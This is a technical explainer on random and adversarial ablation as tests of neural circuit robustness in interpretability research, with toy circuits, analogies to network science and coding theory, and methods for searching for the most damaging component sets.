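# Random and adversarial ablation as tests of whether a neural circuit is robust

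## Circuits, ablation and the two removal curves

Ablation is the removal of part of a neural network to measure what that part contributes. Researchers use it mostly in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a network's outputs back to its internal computations. Random ablation removes parts chosen at random, while adversarial ablation removes the parts whose loss does the most damage. The two can give very different results for the same network. For example, a behaviour may survive the loss of dozens of randomly chosen parts but collapse when a single well-chosen part is removed. Comparing the two helps show whether the behaviour depends on a few parts, has backups that can take over, or is spread over many parts that each contribute a little.

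### Components and circuits

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. Each entry in such a list is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes this stream as a shared channel running through the model. Attention heads read from the stream, carry information from one token's position to another's, and add their results back. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons), which contain the MLP neurons, also read from the stream and add to it, but they process each position separately. Since every head and block adds to the same stream, the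 output of any one can reach any later one.

A component is any unit a researcher can remove. It may be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, an edge (the connection that carries one unit's output to another), a learned feature or a piece of a weight matrix. The choice of unit determines how many components a model has. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads. Li and Subramani count 234 heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B. When they count individual MLP neurons instead, the models they study have between 229,376 and 350,208.

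A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. Everything else in the network is the circuit's complement. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the simplest examples, a pair of attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies some information about each token into the token after it. The later head uses that information to find a previous occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. If B followed A earlier in the text, the pair makes the model more likely to predict B the next time A appears. Part of the evidence is that ablating such heads, or knocking them out, removed much of small models' ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones.

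*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger circuit, which interpretability researchers have tested more than any other. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. The paper attributes most of this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a group of "name mover" heads copies the remaining name to the output.

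### What takes the component's place

To ablate a component, the experimenter has to choose what later components receive in place of its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input, usually a near-copy of the original with the decisive detail changed, such as the names in a sentence. In each case the experimenter knows which component was removed, so ablation fits what coding theorists call an erasure, a loss at a known position.

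Zero is the crudest of these values. Wang and colleagues note that it is arbitrary and that later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. Zero ablation gave them noisy results, and they used means instead. Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. If every reference sentence has a name in the same slot, ablating a head removes its information about which name appears there but keeps its signal that some name belongs there. Miller and colleagues also found that a circuit's score changes considerably with such choices.

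### The two curves

Let P(S) be a network's performance on some behaviour after a researcher removes a set S of its components. Performance might be accuracy or the logit difference, which is the gap between the network's raw scores for the right answer and for a wrong one. For each number k, the random curve gives the average of P(S) over all sets of k components, and the adversarial curve gives the lowest. A minimum cannot exceed an average, so the adversarial curve is never above the random one. The worst-case tolerance is the largest k for which removing any set of k components leaves performance at or above a threshold that the researcher sets beforehand.

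The two curves separate because a random draw seldom includes the part that matters. Suppose a behaviour in GPT-2 small runs entirely through one of the model's 144 heads. Ten heads picked at random include that head about 7% of the time, so average performance falls by about 7% and the random curve looks nearly flat. The adversarial curve reaches its minimum at k = 1, because removing that one head eliminates the behaviour. This combination of a flat random curve and a low worst-case tolerance is apparent robustness. About 93 of every 100 random draws leave the behaviour intact and the other 7 eliminate it, but a network that lost a little performance in every draw could produce the same average.

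Backups can move the adversarial drop to a higher k. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with logic gates. If a component C works only when A and B both work, disrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If C works when A or B works, disrupting one of them changes nothing, and an experimenter who removes components one at a time will conclude that neither matters. In the second case, if only A and B can be removed, the adversarial curve stays level at k = 1 and collapses at k = 2. If C can be removed too, the curve collapses at k = 1, because the behaviour depends on C and C has no backup.

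When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. This backup behavior is an example of self-repair. Results from the same model's MLP blocks show that removing one component at a time can be misleading. The model still performed well on the task after losing any one block other than the first, but it could not do the task after losing all the blocks other than the first. From those two results alone, we cannot tell whether the blocks act as backups for one another or many of them share a computation.

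Anyone looking for the most damaging set of parts to remove also cannot assume that a large set does more harm than the smaller sets inside it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) construct a toy network in which one part outputs the right answer and two others each contribute the same unwanted bit, so that the two cancel. Removing just one of those two breaks the output, but removing both restores it.

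The adversarial curve therefore takes much more computation to find exactly. A few hundred random draws estimate the random curve well enough, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 481 million different sets of five, and the worst set may be any of them, so in practice researchers approximate. The fastest method, targeted removal, ranks components by an importance score and removes them from the top. A greedy search is slower because at each step it tests every remaining component and removes the one whose absence hurts performance most. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compares random, ranked and greedy deletion on small networks. These approximations can overestimate a network's robustness but not underestimate it, because no set they find can do more damage than the worst one.

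### Origins in network science

Engineers and mathematicians studied how networks withstand losses long before anyone studied this in language models. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, credits random graph theory with the first results on the reliability of networks that lose links, beginning with Moore and Shannon in 1956. The best-known account of the contrast between random failure and deliberate attack is *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* by Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000).

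Albert and colleagues compared two kinds of artificial network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links are placed between nodes at random, so nearly all nodes have a similar number. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes have one or two links and a few hubs have a great many. They measured damage by the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random left this length unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the evenly linked network, the method of choosing nodes made no substantial difference. They attribute the scale-free result to the fact that nearly all nodes in that network have few links, so random removal rarely hits a hub. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes behaved like the scale-free model. Removing 2.5% of its nodes at random had no effect on path length, while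 removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it.

Kaiser, Martin and colleagues (2007) applied the method to brains in *Simulation of Robustness against Lesions of Cortical Networks*. They started from the puzzle that people can recover from losing a good deal of brain tissue, yet a small lesion in the wrong place, such as Broca's area, can cause a severe deficit. They deleted areas one at a time from published maps of the connections between cortical areas in the macaque (66 areas, 608 connections) and the cat (56 areas, 814 connections). When they deleted areas at random, in 50 repeated runs, paths lengthened slowly. When they deleted the most highly connected remaining area at each step, paths lengthened steeply and the network soon broke into fragments. The macaque network's response fell within the range for scale-free networks of the same size, and the cat's largely did.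 These simulations concern only wiring, since path length is at best a proxy for what a brain can still do.

Random and adversarial removal can also be compared in neural networks, but the attacker has to choose targets differently. On the Internet, an attacker can rank targets by counting their links. In a transformer, the residual stream connects each component to every later one, so the number of links indicates little beyond the component's layer. The experimenter has to estimate each component's importance from the network's behaviour, or search for the important components.

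### Robust behaviour and faithful explanation

Random and adversarial ablation can test whether a network's behaviour survives when parts of the circuit, or of the network as a whole, are removed. They can also test a researcher's claim that the circuit explains the behaviour. If it does, removing parts of the complement (the components outside the circuit) while keeping the circuit intact should change little. A sharp drop in performance counts against the explanation, because it shows that components assumed to be irrelevant contributed to the behaviour. When the removed components belong to the circuit, a sharp drop confirms that they matter and may reveal a bottleneck.

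Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour for the same internal reasons. Ablation tests usually measure only whether the outputs match. The standard test removes the circuit's entire complement at once, but this is only one of a vast number of subsets that could be removed, and not necessarily the hardest test. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that push against the correct answer, so a complement could contain helpful and harmful parts whose effects roughly cancel. Removing them all together would then hide effects that would show up if only some were removed.

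A set of components is usually called necessary if removing it from an otherwise intact network destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything else is removed. A backup outside the circuit can make both tests misleading. Suppose A and B can each do the job, but the circuit includes only A. If we remove everything outside the circuit, B is lost but A still does the job, so the circuit passes as sufficient. If we remove A instead, B takes over, so the circuit looks unnecessary. Wang and colleagues added completeness to their criteria for this kind of reason. It requires a circuit to contain all the components that the model uses for the task, though their own circuit did not pass the hardest of their tests.

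In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) score both necessity and sufficiency. They study how language models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". Let G be the model's average preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference of log probabilities, and let G′ be the same preference after mean ablation of a component. Necessity is (G − G′)/G, the share of the preference that ablation removes. To measure sufficiency, they insert the component's activations from the matching sentence with a plural subject and measure how far the verb preference moves towards that of the plural sentence. They do this instead of ablating the complement, which they consider hard to define for a single component. A sufficiency score of 1 means that inserting the activations shifts the preference as much as changing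 the subject itself.

Restoring an activation is a weaker test of sufficiency than keeping the circuit and removing the rest of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate why with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head carries "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring that neuron's activation in a run on unrelated words brings back the answer because the activation already contains the result of the earlier steps, but an ordinary run still needs the head.

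Necessary and sufficient sets can also differ greatly in size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the circuits sufficient for a task about animacy were often large and distributed, yet ablating just the 20 highest-ranked edges lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. The significance of that drop depends on how much ablating 20 random edges would have lowered faithfulness. Li and Subramani include such a comparison in their definition of necessity. They measure how much more accuracy falls when they ablate the circuit than when they ablate a random set from outside the circuit with the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. In effect, they compare targeted and random removal at a single value of k.

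### Three kinds of adversary

"Adversarial" has more than one meaning in this literature. In the strict sense of adversarial ablation, the adversary chooses which components to remove, while a fixed rule sets the inputs and the replacement values. The adversarial curve shows the outcome.

Another adversary keeps the set of removed components fixed and chooses the values that replace them. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit robust to this if its output stays within a set distance of the full model's output for every combination of values that the removed components can produce over a continuous region of inputs. They use verification software to prove this property on vision models that are standard in verification research. Testing a few sampled replacement values could not prove it, because values that were not sampled may still push the output beyond the set distance.

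An adversary can also choose the inputs. A circuit may agree with the model on average but diverge from it on particular sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such sentences. They ran the indirect object circuit on a million pairs, each containing an ordinary sentence and one that supplied the replacement activations. The divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case, and the worst cases often involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace. Because each pair also fixes the replacement values, their search tests inputs and values together, while the set of removed components stays the same.

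## What theory says each pair of curves implies

Simple arithmetic gives both curves exactly for an invented circuit. Suppose a model has 144 attention heads, as GPT-2 small does, and a behaviour that either works or fails. The random curve is then the share of random draws in which the behaviour works. The behaviour could depend on the heads in one of three ways. In the *chain*, three particular heads must all be present. In the *copies*, any one of three particular heads is enough. In the *quorum*, all 144 heads contribute equally, and the behaviour works as long as at least half (72) remain.

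### Fourteen heads out of 144

If we remove 14 of the model's 144 heads at random, the chain works only if all three of its heads are among the 130 left, which happens in (130 × 129 × 128)/(144 × 143 × 142), or 73.4%, of draws. The copies fail only if all three heads are among the 14 removed, which happens in (14 × 13 × 12)/(144 × 143 × 142), or about 0.075%, of draws, so the behaviour works in 99.93% of them. The quorum always works, because 130 heads are well over half. An adversary has to remove one head to break the chain, three to break the copies and 73 to break the quorum.

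| | Chain | Copies | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with 1 head removed at random | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Works with 14 removed at random | 73.4% | 99.93% | 100% |
| Works with 72 removed at random | 12.2% | 87.8% | 100% |
| Works with 73 removed at random | 11.7% | 87.2% | 0% |
| Works with 100 removed at random | 2.7% | 66.8% | 0% |
| Heads an adversary has to remove | 1 | 3 | 73 |

Randomly removing 14 heads barely separates the copies from the quorum, although the adversary must remove 24 times as many heads to break the quorum as to break the copies. When 100 heads are removed at random, the copies still work in about 67% of draws and the quorum in none, so an experimenter who relied on heavy random removal would rank the copies as more robust, the opposite of the adversarial ranking.

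Sager and colleagues score their networks by the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of neurons deleted at random. From no heads deleted to all 144, that area is 0.25 for the chain, 0.75 for the copies and 0.50 for the quorum. This ranking is fair if the losses are random, since the copies are more likely to survive the loss of 100 arbitrary heads, but it is the wrong ranking for judging how small a set of heads can destroy the behaviour.

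### What random draws can miss

The random curve depends only slightly on the worst case. At each k, the failure rate is the fraction of sets of k heads whose ablation destroys the behaviour, so the worst-case tolerance is one less than the smallest k with a failure rate above zero. For the copies, this k is 3, and only one of the 487,344 possible sets of three heads destroys the behaviour. The random curve therefore falls by about two parts in a million, which is too little to see on a plot.

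Random draws that remove more heads reveal the failure more often, though still not reliably. If an experimenter tries 1,000 random draws of 14 heads on the copies, the chance that all 1,000 leave the behaviour intact is about 47%. It takes around 4,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If 1,000 draws produce no failure, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence that randomly removing 14 heads fails less than about 0.3% of the time, but not whether removing some set of three heads could destroy the behaviour.

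A single bottleneck is much easier to find. The chain fails in more than a quarter of random draws of 14 heads, and ablating each of the 144 heads one at a time identifies all three heads in the chain.

### Hitting sets and disjoint routes

A group of components is sufficient if the behaviour works whenever the whole group is intact. To destroy the behaviour, an adversary has to remove at least one component from every sufficient group. A set of components that does this is called a hitting set. The numbers 1, 3 and 73 are the sizes of the smallest such sets, called minimum hitting sets, for the chain, the copies and the quorum. The chain has one minimal sufficient group, containing three heads, so removing any one of them is enough. The copies have three minimal sufficient groups of one head each, so the adversary has to remove all three. In the quorum, every group of 72 heads is sufficient,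 so the adversary has to leave fewer than 72, which means removing 73.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the minimum hitting set of all faithful circuits is the smallest "blocking set", their term for a set of components whose loss leaves no faithful circuit. They also prove that the minimum hitting set of all blocking sets is the smallest faithful circuit, so a complete list of the ways to destroy a behaviour would be enough to find that circuit.

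Their proof requires monotonicity, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues show that this holds if a faithful circuit must match the model for every value the removed components might take within a certain range. The range must include the values the model itself produces and any mixture of them. A component returned to the circuit then takes a value that the test already covered. An ordinary ablation test uses only one replacement value per component, so it doesn't guarantee monotonicity.

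An experimenter can set limits on the number of removals an adversary needs without a full list of sufficient groups. The size of any destroying set that a search finds is an upper limit. If there are r sufficient groups and no two share a component, r is a lower limit, because no single removal can damage two of them. This lower limit can be far too low. The quorum splits into only two separate groups of 72, which gives a lower limit of two, but the adversary needs 73 removals. If a behaviour needs any two of three heads, every two sufficient pairs overlap, so the lower limit is one, but the adversary has to remove two heads.

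The lower limit is exact when a behaviour works as long as one unbroken route leads from input to output. Menger's theorem (1927) says that the smallest number of components whose removal cuts every route equals the largest number of routes that share no component. If that largest number is three, the adversary needs exactly three removals. A second version of the theorem, for edges, can give a different number for the same circuit. If two routes share a head but no edges, an adversary who can remove only edges needs two removals to cut both, while one who can remove heads needs one. Standard network flow algorithms quickly find the number of separate routes, but the general minimum hitting set problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

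Routes describe a circuit adequately only if each component can work with any one of its inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits with AND and OR gates, as Heimersheim and Nanda do, and also with ADDER gates, in which each input contributes part of the result. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

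Chen and colleagues also work out what a minimal circuit must contain when the gates feed the output directly. A circuit that preserves the behaviour needs every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. A circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs one input of each AND gate and every input of each OR gate. These are the sufficient groups and hitting sets described earlier, and they explain why two methods can report different circuits for one behaviour without either being wrong. Chen and colleagues add that methods which rank edges by a gradient estimate of their individual effects find none of an OR gate's edges when they use ablation. Targeted removal based on such a ranking would leave the OR gate's redundant inputs until last.

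### Minimum distance and typical losses

Coding theorists have studied the same gap since the late 1940s. A code protects a message by turning it into a longer string of bits, called a codeword. The minimum distance d is the smallest number of positions in which any two codewords differ. If an adversary erases any d − 1 positions, every two codewords still differ in at least one remaining position, so the receiver can tell which was sent. If the adversary erases the d positions where the two closest codewords differ, the receiver cannot tell them apart. A code therefore tolerates d − 1 erasures in the worst case.

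For random erasures, theorists study the rate, which is the number of message bits per transmitted bit. The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which the receiver can recover the message with probability approaching 1 as codewords get longer. If each bit is lost independently with probability p, the capacity is 1 − p. Abbe, Shpilka and Wigderson (2014), in *Reed-Muller codes for random erasures and errors*, trace the two approaches to the field's founding papers, in which Claude Shannon sought recovery from most corruptions and Richard Hamming sought recovery from all of them.

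*Causal Erasure Channels* (Bassily and Smith, 2014) compares random and adversarial erasure. When half the bits are lost at random, a good code can still achieve a rate of one message bit for every two bits sent. To survive an adversary who erases a fraction p of n bits, every pair of codewords must differ in at least pn + 1 positions, and the achievable rate is zero once p reaches a half. The paper also considers a weaker adversary who sees the bits one at a time and must decide whether to erase each before seeing the next. This adversary can read the start of a codeword, pick another codeword that starts the same way, and erase every later bit on which the two differ. The rate then cannot exceed 1 − 2p. With a quarter of the bits erased, that is at most 0.5, compared with 0.75 for random losses. An attacker with incomplete knowledge can therefore do much more damage than random removal,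 which is encouraging for researchers who can only approximate the adversarial curve.

Reed–Muller codes show how much better a code can tolerate random erasures than adversarial ones. One such code has codewords of 524,288 bits, a rate of a half and a minimum distance of 1,024, so an adversary can make a message unrecoverable by erasing 0.2% of the positions. Yet *Reed-Muller Codes Achieve Capacity on Erasure Channels* (Kudekar, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proves that as Reed–Muller codes with a rate of a half get longer, the chance of recovery tends to 1 for any randomly erased fraction below a half. The minimum distance grows only roughly as the square root of the codeword's length, so the fraction an adversary needs to erase shrinks towards zero.

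These codes are directly linked to hitting sets. Kudekar and colleagues note that the receiver can recover the message if and only if the erased positions do not cover all the 1s of any nonzero codeword. The destroying sets are therefore those that cover all the 1s of at least one nonzero codeword, and almost no random draw below the capacity limit contains such a set.

The proof relies on symmetry. The positions of a Reed–Muller code can be rearranged so that any pair takes the place of any other pair while the code as a whole stays the same. For a yes-or-no property with this much symmetry, the chance of failure jumps from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of erased fractions. The random curve of a long Reed–Muller code therefore resembles that of the quorum, staying level until about half the positions are gone and then dropping steeply. Their adversarial curves are very different,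 so a late, steep drop under random removal is not evidence of a high worst-case tolerance.

Knowing that all components are equally important doesn't help either. Every position in a Reed–Muller code matters equally, so an importance score would rank them all the same, and targeted removal would amount to random removal. The same may be true of the evenly linked network of Albert and colleagues, where attacking the nodes with the most links did no more harm than random failure. Searching for damaging combinations of nodes might have led to more harmful attacks.

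The tolerance to missing symbols that an ideal decoder could achieve for a code is an upper bound on the network's tolerance to missing heads. The decoder is given the positions of the missing symbols and can use the best possible decoding method. The network's later layers have fixed weights and receive no signal that an earlier head is missing, so they may fail even when the remaining heads still carry all the information needed.

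### A neuron built to survive any single loss

*CodNN* (Raviv, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applies a simple code to neurons. It starts with a neuron that has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equal to 1 or −1. The neuron outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. For the inputs 1, −1 and 1, the sum is −1, so the neuron outputs −1. If x₂ is lost and replaced by 0, the sum becomes 0 and the neuron wrongly outputs 1.

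They add a fourth input, the parity r = x₁x₂x₃, so the neuron computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + r. For all eight combinations of x₁, x₂ and x₃, this sum is 2 or −2, with the correct sign. Losing any one input, including r, changes the sum by exactly 1, so it cannot reach zero and the output stays correct, but losing two can bring it to zero.

The two removal curves follow from the same eight combinations. The original neuron gives the right output for six of the eight after losing any one input. With the parity input added, it is right for all eight after losing any one input and for six after losing any two. Because the damage depends only on how many inputs are removed, not which ones, the random and adversarial curves coincide up to two removals. The code raises the number of lost inputs the neuron can tolerate in the worst case from 0 to 1.

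Parity requires far fewer extra inputs than copying. Protecting a neuron with 100 inputs against the loss of any one of them takes 100 extra inputs with copying and one with parity. Raviv and colleagues prove that parity gives this protection when the neuron's weights are all 1 or −1. They extend the method to other weights by repeating each input in proportion to the size of its weight, but guarantee an advantage over copying only when the weights are small enough in total.

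In this example, the parity input makes up for the loss of any one of x₁, x₂ or x₃, even though it is not a copy of any of them. Searching a trained model for heads with duplicate functions would not find this kind of protection. The guarantee also depends on what replaces the lost input. Replacing a 1 with −1 moves the sum by 2, twice as far as replacing it with zero, and one such change can make the output wrong.

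### When contributions add up

The behaviours so far either work or fail. Suppose instead that performance is the sum of fixed, non-negative shares from n components, and that the shares add up to 1. Removing k components at random removes k/n of the total on average, so the random curve is a straight line from 1 to 0 however unequal the shares are. The adversary removes the largest shares first, so the adversarial curve drops steeply and then flattens.

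The area between the curves measures how unequal the components' shares are. Economists describe inequality with the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income held by the poorest fraction x of a population. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between this curve and the straight line that would result if all incomes were equal. After an adversary removes the fraction x of components with the largest shares, only the combined share of the smallest fraction 1 − x remains. The adversarial curve is therefore the Lorenz curve reversed left to right, and the area between it and the random curve is half the Gini coefficient.

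Suppose one head contributes 0.55 and nine others contribute 0.05 each. The random curve falls by 0.1 per removal. The adversarial curve falls to 0.45 at the first removal and then by 0.05 at each step. The gap between them shrinks by 0.05 per removal, from 0.45 at k = 1 to 0.05 at k = 9. With the horizontal axis scaled to run from 0 to 1, the area between the curves is 0.225 and the Gini coefficient is 0.45.

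A related measure is the participation ratio, which Sager and colleagues define for n non-negative quantities a₁, …, aₙ as (Σaⱼ)²/(nΣaⱼ²). It equals 1 if all the quantities are equal and 1/n if only one is above zero. Multiplying it by n gives an effective count, the number of equal contributors that would produce the same ratio. When the quantities are shares that add up to 1, the effective count is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, the squares add up to 0.325, so the effective count is about 3.1 out of 10. Sager and colleagues apply the formula mainly to the size of each neuron's outgoing weights.

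The two measures can disagree. In a second circuit of ten heads, five contribute 0.19 each and five contribute 0.01 each. The area between the curves is still 0.225, but the effective count rises to 5.5. To remove at least half of the performance, an adversary must ablate three heads in this circuit but only one in the first.

The average of the random draws is the same for every additive circuit, but their spread varies. The variance of performance after removing k components at random is k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)) × (1/N − 1/n), where N is the effective count. With one head removed, the standard deviation is 0.15 for the circuit with one large head and 0.09 for the circuit with five. Random removal can therefore show how concentrated an additive circuit's contributions are, provided that the experimenter reports the spread of the draws as well as their mean.

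### What breaks the additive reading

A threshold can make a behaviour depend on one head even when many heads contribute to it. In the earlier example, one head contributes 0.55 and nine contribute 0.05 each. If the behaviour works only when at least 0.5 of the total remains, it works exactly when the large head is present, because the other nine add up to only 0.45. The random curve is the same straight line as before, but the adversarial curve falls to zero at k = 1, and the area between them doubles to 0.45. A circuit in which one head contributed everything would give the same two curves. With the threshold at 0.4, the adversary needs to remove three heads to break the behaviour. Accuracy has a threshold of this kind, because an answer counts as right until the evidence for it falls below the evidence for some other answer.

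Backups cause a different error when an experimenter estimates shares from single removals. Every head in the copies gets a share of zero, so the participation ratio is undefined or reflects only measurement noise.

Under random ablation, a mixture of gates can have exactly the same average curve as an additive circuit. Chen and colleagues use a toy circuit in which two components feed an AND gate, two others feed an OR gate, and the circuit adds the results. If each gate supplies half of the performance and only the four input components can be removed, random removal of one, two, three and four components leaves 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 on average. This is a straight line because the early losses in the AND gate and the delayed losses in the OR gate cancel in the average. Four independent components with a share of 0.25 each would give the same line. The adversarial curves differ, with values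 of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 for the gates and 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for the independent components.

Contributions of opposite sign make both measures hard to interpret. Suppose two heads contribute 1 each and a third contributes −1, for a total of 1 again. The random curve is still a straight line. The adversary removes the two helpful heads first, so performance falls from 1 to 0 to −1, then returns to 0 when the third head is removed. Twice the area between the curves is now about 1.33, although a Gini coefficient for non-negative shares cannot exceed 1. A participation ratio based on absolute sizes gives an effective count of 3 because it ignores the difference between helpful and harmful heads.

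When some parts of a network cancel each other, the chance of success under random ablation can rise as more parts are removed. The toy network of Hadad and colleagues has one part that supplies the right answer, two pairs that cancel and a sixth part that contributes nothing, all combined by exclusive-or (1 if an odd number of inputs are 1). The output stays right for every input after the removal of 17% of single parts, 13% of sets of two, 30% of sets of three and 33% of sets of four. In a network like this, the worst-case tolerance has to stop at the first k where removing some set of k parts destroys the behaviour, even if larger removals restore it.

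### Ideal patterns

Actual networks are likely to combine several of these structures, so their curves will fall between the ideal ones. Albert and colleagues tested two networks that come close to ideal structures. The evenly linked network broke into small fragments once about 28% of its nodes were gone, and it behaved similarly under random removal and attack. The scale-free network broke apart at about 18% under attack, but under random removal it shrank slowly and held together until most of its nodes were gone.

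The table below gives the ideal patterns, the circuit each suggests, and another explanation an experimenter would have to rule out. For example, noise can make an adversarial curve look worse than it is, because a search for the lowest score also selects scores that are low by chance.

| Random curve | Adversarial curve | Circuit it suggests | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | Drops at once | A bottleneck, as in the chain | A search that exploited noise in the scores |
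| Level until late | Drops at nearly the same late point | A distributed behaviour with spare capacity, as in the quorum | A search that missed a small destroying set, as a ranking would in a Reed–Muller code |
| Drops early | Drops early | Nearly every component is necessary; if 100 of 144 heads must all be present, one random removal breaks the behaviour 69% of the time | Replacement values that disrupt the network whichever component is removed |
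| Flat at first, then a slow decline | Level for single removals, then a collapse at a small k | Backups, as in the copies | A metric with a threshold, which does not register the first losses |
| Rises at some k | May rise again after a fall | Components whose effects cancel, as in the exclusive-or network | Too few random draws, or a search that missed worse sets at larger k |

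## Searching for the most damaging set of components

The chain, the copies and the quorum have exact adversarial curves because we know in advance which heads each one needs. We don't know this for a trained network, so we have to remove sets of components and measure the effect, and there are too many sets to try them all. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million sets of four. If it takes one second to run all the test prompts with a given set removed, testing every triple takes between five and six days, every set of four about 200 days, and every set of five about 15 years. Smaller units, such as the edges between components, form even more sets. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) counts 2,041 edges between GPT-2's heads and MLP blocks, which form about 1.4 billion triples. Even if we had a full list of sufficient groups, finding the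 smallest set that includes a component from every group is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. An adversarial curve for a trained network therefore usually shows only the most damaging sets that the search found, and there may be worse ones.

### Five search procedures

The simplest form of targeted removal takes out each component alone and ranks components by how far performance falls. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that this requires one evaluation per attention head. It traces the method to Michel and colleagues (2019), who applied it to the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. A network in which other heads compensate for whichever one is removed would give the same result.

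Ranking components by their individual effects also does not account for overlap. Suppose heads A and B together supply 60% of a behaviour's performance, C and D together supply the other 40%, and each pair needs both of its members. Removing A or B alone lowers performance by 60%, and removing C or D lowers it by 40%, so A and B rank as the most damaging pair. Removing both leaves 40% of the performance, while removing A and C leaves none.

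Experimenters can also rank components without ablating any of them. Sager and colleagues measure how much a network uses a neuron by the norm (overall size) of its outgoing weights, because at a given activation a neuron with small outgoing weights has little effect on the output. This requires no evaluations, but it ignores how strongly the neuron fires. In a network of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the neuron's score.

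Attribution scores depend on activations. Many of them use a gradient, the rate at which performance would change if the experimenter turned a component down slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this rate for every component at once. A single gradient can be too small for an important component whose effect has levelled off, so Senthil Kumar averages gradients along a path between a model with every edge replaced and the current model.

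An attacker's ranking also has to keep the sign of each component's contribution. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits the model's score for its predicted token into the amounts that individual MLP neurons and attention-head channels add or subtract. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, the subtracted amounts were, at the median, 20 times as large as the net amount supporting the token. A ranking by absolute size therefore selects many components whose removal helps the prediction.

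Greedy removal repeats the single-component tests after each removal. This solves the example with A, B, C and D, because once A is removed, removing B causes no further loss and removing C causes a 40% loss. Choosing k of n components takes nk − k(k − 1)/2 evaluations, which is 429 for three of GPT-2 small's heads and 1,925 for 14. Wang and colleagues used a greedy search in their completeness test, and Sager and colleagues use one on networks that do modular addition.

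Gradient ascent on continuous masks gives each component a setting mᵢ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). Later components receive mᵢaᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)rᵢ, where aᵢ is the component's usual output and rᵢ is the replacement value. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) calls a circuit with on-or-off settings "hard" and one with real-valued settings "soft". The experimenter computes how the damage would change with each setting, moves all the settings in the direction that increases it, and repeats, with a penalty or cap to limit the total removed. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. The k components with the lowest settings become the proposed set. The experimenter still has to ablate that set fully, because a soft mask may cause damage by weakening many components at once, which removing k components cannot reproduce.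 Researchers who split weight matrices into pieces optimise masks in a similar way.

The last procedure is exhaustive enumeration, which tests every set up to some size. It requires no assumptions about how components interact, but the amount of compute it needs limits it to small sets or small circuits.

### How the copies defeat ranking and greedy search

Since any one of the three copies is enough for the behaviour, a ranking by single effects gives all 144 heads a score of zero. A greedy search starts with the same measurements, so its first step is a 144-way tie. Removing one copy doesn't break the tie, because either of the other two is still enough. If the experimenter breaks ties at random, it takes 72.5 removals on average to remove two of the copies, and the next step then finds the third. In a real network, noise would break the ties, or the search would first remove components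 with small separate effects.

Random search does better here. A greedy search for 14 heads takes 1,925 evaluations and has about a 2% chance of destroying the behaviour. If the experimenter instead tests 1,925 random sets of 14 heads, the chance that at least one set contains all three copies is about 76%.

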